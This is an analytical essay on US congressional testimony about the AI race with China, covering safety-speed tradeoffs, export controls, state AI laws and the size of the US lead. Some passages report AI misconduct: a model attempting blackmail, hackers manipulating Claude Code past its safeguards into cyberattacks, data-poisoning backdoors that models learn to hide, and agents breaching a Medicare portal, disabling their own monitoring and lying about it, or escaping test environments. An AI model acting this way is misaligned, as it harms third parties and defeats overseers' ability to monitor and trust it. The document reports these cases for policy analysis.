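- *Prepare* meant a classified government program to measure how likely AI systems are to escape control or serve as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he also wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing about limits on superintelligence that each side could verify.

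The two races are hard to separate because they involve the same companies, chips and researchers. Beall did not explain how the country could accelerate in the commercial race without also bringing superintelligence closer. He came closest to an answer when Representative Nathaniel Moran asked him for a red line. Beall said the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors, and that the government has to be testing systems at that point. This identifies a time for caution, but testing does not stop anyone unless somebody has the power to act on a bad result.

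Representative Ritchie Torres said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and he wanted the United States to pursue it with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. When Torres questioned him, Clark pointed out that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, had been developed by private companies from the start, but he did not challenge the idea that the country should race to superintelligence.

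### Does safety cost speed?

Representative Dusty Johnson told Clark that "safety and speed are conflicting values" and that prioritizing one means giving up some of the other. Clark replied that Anthropic had not seen a tradeoff so far. Johnson said that he wanted to believe that but that resources were scarce, and he asked the third witness whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down.

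"Absolutely," said Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank. He worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. He gave no evidence for this, and Toner had already pointed to the rules Beijing imposes on its developers. But Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, also described regulation as part of the government's role where necessary, and he told Dunn that simply letting the free market rule would be a mistake.

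Clark later undercut his earlier answer. When Representative Ro Khanna asked about mandatory testing, Clark said the question showed the difficulty of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", which implies a tradeoff between the two. But a measure can slow development somewhat and still help a country lead, and Clark and Beall offered four reasons to think that safety helps the United States do so.

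**Trust brings in customers.** Clark compared AI to cars, which people buy because they have seat belts and airbags. Safety technology made the car market bigger, and American companies compete on it. He thought reliable AI would likewise draw buyers away from Chinese products. Toner similarly argued in May that consumers trust some products less when they learn AI is involved.

This argument is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as false answers. It is much weaker for the dangers Clark described. Customers have little reason to pay for a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon, because the refusal mostly protects strangers, whereas a seat belt protects the person who buys the car. DeepSeek's app was popular despite its weak safeguards. The history of cars also suggests a different policy from Clark's, because the federal government has required seat belts in new cars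 since 1968.

**Early rules could prevent an overreaction.** Beall said that a hands-off approach to nuclear energy had led to an accident, and then to such heavy regulation that the country lost access to a power source it now needs for data centers. He argued that sensible federal rules on AI today could prevent a repeat. Clark agreed that if Congress failed to set rules, extreme ones would quickly follow an accident.

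The history of nuclear power does not support this argument well. The federal government licensed commercial reactors from the 1950s, long before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and orders for new reactors had already fallen before the accident. Early rules prevented neither the accident nor the tougher regulation that followed. The general point that accidents prompt regulation is more convincing, since the OpenAI accident of July 2026 immediately led to a testing bill.

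**The lead depends on relative speed.** Beall told the committee to compare how fast the two countries are moving, because the United States can keep its lead by slowing China as well as by speeding up. Suppose that safety testing costs American developers three months and that chip controls cost Chinese developers five. These numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works:

| Policy | Change in the US lead |
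|---|---|
| Testing only | 3 months smaller |
| Chip controls only | 5 months larger |
| Both | 2 months larger |

With both policies, the United States tests its models and still ends up further ahead. But testing does not add to the lead, which would grow by five months without it. The argument shows that the country can take time for safety without losing ground if its export controls work. That was also Amodei's "breathing room" argument in 2023. It fails if the controls are weak. If they delayed China by only one month, the same testing would shrink the lead by two months.

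Mahnken's own description of China as a "fast follower", which improves on other countries' inventions, gives Beall some further support. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, points out that going faster is a poor response to a fast follower, because the follower will speed up too. It makes more sense to ask what helps China follow.

Moran asked how the United States could make the most of AI systems that do AI research. Clark answered that nobody would want the next model to be designed by one that occasionally tries blackmail. He said a country that neglects this problem will lose the race.

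This is the best of the four arguments, because here safety is part of making the technology work. If AI systems come to improve themselves, as Schmidt predicted, a developer that cannot trust them must either slowly check all their work or risk building on work they have sabotaged. But companies may not do enough safety work on their own. A company in a close race might accept a small chance of failure to stay ahead, especially if the harm would fall mostly on other people. Toner's account of launch dates at AI companies suggests this is a real danger.

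### What the approach gained and cost

Members of the committee took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and several raised it themselves. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". He was working on the AGI Safety Act, a bill that would require AGI to follow human values and the law. Jill Tokuda asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of their own systems. Johnson said that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention.

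The witnesses were not solely responsible for this, since Krishnamoorthi spoke before they did. But accepting the race probably made it easier to discuss these dangers before a committee that exists to compete with China. No member accused Clark or Beall of wanting to help Beijing.

The drawback was clearest when Khanna asked Clark whether some high-risk uses of AI should require a minimum level of outside testing. Clark said it was too early. Government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year, and could then consider whether voluntary testing was enough. Two years earlier, Amodei had asked the Senate to require safety tests before release. If agreeing on the tests took until mid-2026 and powerful AI arrived at the end of that year, as Clark forecast, Congress would have only about six months to pass a law.

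Clark wanted a federal framework based on transparency, but said that without one the country should keep the option of acting at the state level. Beall preferred federal rules that would override state laws. The Senate voted down the moratorium on state AI laws six days later.

Moran's questions show what a sympathetic listener could take from Clark's message. Moran said winning the race was one of the things Clark had called "absolutely most important", and asked him for the top priority. Clark named electric power, then computing power, and only then the government's ability to set standards and check safety. Moran later agreed with Beall that AI building its own successors was a critical red line, but then added, "We have to win this race."

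### The alliance over chips and model theft

Export controls had more allies than any other part of the safety advocates' program. People who worry about losing control of AI want more time for safety work, and China hawks want to keep a rival weak, so both can support the same limits on chips. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. But it gave up some revenue in September 2025, when it barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models anywhere in the world.

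In written answers that month, Clark warned against selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China and asked Congress to make CAISI permanent. In December Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor the United States could control. Three of his four recommendations aimed to deny China chips, tools and remote access to American models.

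AI safety came up in the fourth, a set of voluntary standards for "trusted AI" that the United States and its allies would develop. The standards could start with a recommendation that developers test models before release and publish the results. Chhabra listed "misaligned behavior", in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, among the risks of Chinese models. Clark had used Claude to illustrate the same problem.

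Chhabra said that hackers working for the Chinese state had manipulated an American model, Anthropic's Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. He called for better AI for cyber defense. The case also weakens the simple contrast between safe American models and dangerous Chinese ones, since the attackers got around the American model's safeguards.

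One statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee did not address safety at all. It was delivered on January 14, 2026, after President Trump had agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, published it as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). The witness compared the sales to giving China the technology that makes American nuclear submarines quiet, and urged Congress to reverse them. The spoken statement warned at length about what China's military could do with AI, but did not mention that anyone might lose control of it.

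By spring the alliance had a second cause, the copying of American models. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told the Select Committee about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cited Anthropic's report that such campaigns had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. Mahmood thought this might explain why Chinese models are consistently a few months behind. If he is right, Beall's argument about relative speed is stronger, because a safety review that delays an American release would also delay the copies.

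Mahmood also drew on safety research, describing experiments in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data gave a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Some attempts to train the backdoor away only taught the model to hide it. At the 2025 hearing, Clark had warned about backdoors in Chinese models that Americans might use. Mahmood worried that Chinese agents could plant them in American models. Backdoors are a real safety problem that a hawk can take up without accepting that a model might go wrong with no enemy involved.

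David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, gave the Senate Banking Committee a fuller program in June. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) supported six bills on chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and model theft. One was the Remote Access Security Act, recommended by Beall a year earlier, which would stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through the cloud. Feith treated Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning about AI-enabled hacking and expected similar shocks in biology, but said nothing about loss of control. He also argued that strict export controls are consistent with "light-touch regulation at home". This separates export controls from domestic regulation, which Beall's argument about relative speed had joined, since the United States would gain time on China without having to use any of it for safety.

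Toner linked American leadership in AI to safety. At an April 22, 2026 Senate Judiciary hearing on Chinese theft of American technology, she supported sharing intelligence and helping companies detect misuse of their models. But she told Senator Josh Hawley that, as things stood, the winner of any race between the two countries "is the AI", as CSET (2026) reported. She still wanted American industry to stay ahead of China's, though she said the country would have gained nothing if that came "at the expense of AI overrunning the entire planet".

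## Objections to the race frame and the evidence on both cases

Other critics go further than Toner and reject the race frame itself. Some say it distracts Congress from harm that AI is already doing to Americans, and others say China is not running the race that Washington describes.

### Kak and Thierer on state laws

On May 21, 2025, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI rules, a week after the committee's Republicans approved the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The witnesses included Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of the big technology companies, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

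Kak kept the word "race" but changed what it meant. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), she said the race had to deliver victories "first and foremost to the American people" and should be a race to the top. Her opening statement did not mention China. She described harms that a bigger lead over China would not have prevented. She blamed a Character.AI chatbot for the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida, and told of a Texas grandmother who got a call asking for bail money in what sounded exactly like her grandson's voice. Older automated systems had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud.

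In *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), Thierer told the subcommittee that state rules would undercut the effort to stay ahead of China. Like Cruz, he credited American leadership in technology to the light regulation of the 1990s. He said state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months, and that an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage might face hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. Thierer said consumers would still be protected under a moratorium because existing laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products already apply to AI. He also pointed out that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had asked Congress to override an AI law he had signed.

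The 1,000 figure counts bills, not laws, and Kak said about half of them dealt with deepfakes. Thierer makes a good case that conflicting rules burden small companies. Representative Lori Trahan, who opposed the moratorium, agreed that a patchwork of state laws is bad for business and consumers. But Thierer did not estimate how far any state law would set back the companies that compete with China's best developers.

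Marc Bhargava, a venture capitalist on the same panel, credited startups with the American lead, noting that few people had heard of OpenAI before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Kak argued that startups depend on Big Tech for computing power and access to customers, so light rules mostly help the big companies. She also objected to relying on existing law, saying that lawsuits are slow and expensive and come after the harm, which sometimes cannot be undone.

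### Who benefits from the race story

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that people who talk about winning the race rarely say what winning means. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, he complained that most of the talk at the June 2025 hearing with Clark and Beall "assumes the conclusion" that winning is what matters. Members often treated winning as market share without explaining how market share would lead to power. One member feared that a Chinese startup would lock emerging markets into Chinese systems. Mowshowitz said nobody had been able to explain to him how that would work for models that customers can download and run themselves.

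He does accept that countries compete for profits and military strength. Like Beall, he thinks the race to superintelligence matters more, and he expects everyone to lose it by default, whoever gets there first. He was frustrated with Clark, who he thought was holding back what Anthropic knew about the dangers to suit the committee.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has studied race rhetoric for longer than most. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. His more recent *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's strategy of long-term development.

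He and three co-authors have also traced who spread the race story, and one of them summarized the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later decided the warning was only a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety-testing bill would let China take the lead. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including in every policy proposal.

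The article also shows that the race frame alone does little to determine policy. The Biden administration used it to justify cutting off China's chip supply. Trump officials used it to argue for deregulation, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, used it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible.

All this shows that the story is useful to the people who tell it, but whether it is true depends on what China is doing.

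### Is China racing for the same thing?

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Select Committee on April 16, 2026, that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan, 2026). He said they see AI as a general-purpose technology and want to spread it through manufacturing, health care, research and government services. In his view, China is instead racing to make models cheaper to run, to get people to adopt them, and to put AI into robots, cars and other machines.

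The policy documents mostly support him. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI Plus Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does say the country will explore ways to develop general AI, but it doesn't commit to any of them. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would probably require.

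The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money to do it with than US companies. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. China's 2017 national plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Mahmood, who testified alongside Chan, described this as an ambition to overtake the United States.

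In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see no clear sign, "at any rate in public", that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Public documents can't rule out a secret program, but one on the American scale would need an enormous number of advanced chips, which China has trouble getting.

That shortage also makes China's aims harder to judge. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a lack of chips and capital. If the shortage explains much of that focus, China's aims could change once it has more chips. Supporters of export controls can therefore accept Chan's description and still want to keep the controls.

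The answer also depends on which race a witness means. If winning means worldwide adoption, as Brad Smith told the Senate, China is certainly competing and doing well. Chan said that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The two countries' armed forces also compete, whatever their governments think of AGI. The evidence is weakest for the claim that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence, which is the version of the race that makes delay sound most dangerous.

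American policy could still cause such a race. Chan said that US restrictions pushed China into a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

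### How large is the American lead?

Nearly everyone agrees that the United States is ahead, but estimates of the gap run from three months to seven:

- Clark put DeepSeek's R1 about six months behind the leading American models. This was a competitor's judgment of a single model in 2025.
- In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Mahmood cited this figure to Congress.
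- In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

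These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that the gap halved during 2026. Epoch AI's January figure is an average over about three years, while Raschka's describes one day, and the gap varies as each side releases models. A country that looks six months behind can look only three months behind after a strong release. The tests also differ, and a model may nearly match its rivals on a general set of benchmarks but be well behind at hacking. The October figure and Raschka's compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they serve as estimates of the national gap only because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models, so China is ahead among models that anyone can download.

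Chan told Congress that China was "several months or more" behind, which fits any of these estimates. Bhargava said in 2025 that many Chinese models were 85 to 90 percent of the way to the best American ones, but a percentage doesn't show how long it would take to close the remaining gap.

These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. If Chinese companies keep releasing theirs, the gap between released models will shrink even if the gap between the laboratories doesn't. The gap between released models matters for Smith's contest over adoption, but Schmidt's scenario of AI systems that improve themselves depends on the gap between the best models inside the laboratories, which outsiders can't measure well.

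The difference in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but planned spending is similarly unbalanced. Chan said Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

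China has enough electricity. Chan testified that it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, mostly solar and wind. According to Epoch AI, its difficulty is with chips, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and even its best ones use energy less efficiently. China's experience shows that building power plants isn't enough when good chips are scarce. Schmidt's warning about power may still hold for the United States, where chips are easier to get, and Chan also put energy first among the gaps that American policymakers should fix.

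Mahmood attributed China's ability to stay only months behind, despite having much less computing power, to copying by distillation. He thought independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag. Chan agreed that the copying is serious but said it can improve a model only so far. He also pointed to original techniques in Chinese research papers, smuggled chips, and computing power that Chinese companies use overseas. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. This matters for policy because a ban on chip sales would not address copying, and Chinese researchers could still develop original techniques if American models were better protected.

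In Chan's account, the export controls have slowed Chinese developers but have also given China's chipmakers customers. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and by 2025 domestic chips had 41 percent, partly as a direct result of American restrictions on what Nvidia could sell. Chan wanted to keep the controls but expected them to slow China only in the near term.

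### Does safety work cost the lead?

When Representative Johnson told Clark in 2025 that safety and speed conflict, Clark said Anthropic had seen no tradeoff so far. Anthropic has since made one, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said no incident had prompted it. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and alignment is the work of making a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Smaller-scale research continues, and as an experiment the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

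The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect might be so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and other companies don't stop.

If the estimate is right, opponents of safety measures can't call this six-week delay a serious drawback, but it also hasn't given the world much extra time. Its value depends on what Anthropic fixes in those weeks.

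One company's delay also can't show how much of the American lead regulation would use up. Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and it can change its mind. The American lead is measured from whichever American developer is in front, so OpenAI or Google can maintain it while Anthropic waits. A law that applied to all of them would remove that protection. If it stopped every American developer from making progress for six weeks while Chinese developers carried on, it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or about a fifth of a seven-month one. A government review could take longer than six weeks, and companies would find it harder to plan around than a delay they chose themselves.

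However, a law need not stop training. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so it would mainly hinder sales and adoption.

Some people who want more safety work also doubt that it can be done without tradeoffs. Rendall and colleagues say that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, which is close to Johnson's view, but they conclude that countries shouldn't race. Mowshowitz thought Clark was right about 2025, because customers find a reliable model more useful, but he expected the tradeoffs to become much more real later.

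### Would winning be enough?

Clark told Congress that the United States can manage the risks of AI at home but not in China. The following year, American companies had a series of accidents with their own systems.

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

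Four days after Fortune's count, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. In ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic, Clark's employer, has also disclosed that its agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4.

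These cases partly support Clark. The companies found the faults and published them, as he had said American companies do, and none of the cases was a lasting loss of control. CAISI has also found, as Chan told Congress, that Chinese models are worse at basic safety, such as resisting users who try to trick them into breaking their rules. But a country that manages a risk should be able to explain why its systems misbehave and to warn the people affected promptly. OpenAI couldn't explain the misbehavior in October, and it didn't promptly warn the people affected in Australia. The Medicare breach also shows that an American company's accident can happen in another country.

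The shortage of published Chinese cases makes the comparison with China uncertain. Chinese agents may cause fewer accidents, perhaps because they are less capable, or their developers may disclose less about the accidents that occur.

Another argument for winning is that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms. They say it also assumes Washington would choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. A lead of three to seven months would also allow at most that much time for safety work.

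They add that a race makes war more likely, because each side may fear that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. The three published that warning in March 2025, and a month later Schmidt and Wang told the House that America had to win.

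These objections don't make a Chinese lead harmless. Rendall and colleagues call Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, though they note that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States. A witness can consistently hold that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one and that an American lead won't prevent a loss of control over AI.

For that second danger, Chan proposed that the two countries develop common safety protocols and perhaps share information about suspicious use of their models, while still competing fiercely. He reasoned that someone planning an attack could split the work between American and Chinese models so that neither company saw all of it. Bengio had also asked for agreement with China on basic safety rules in 2023. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks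 on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.
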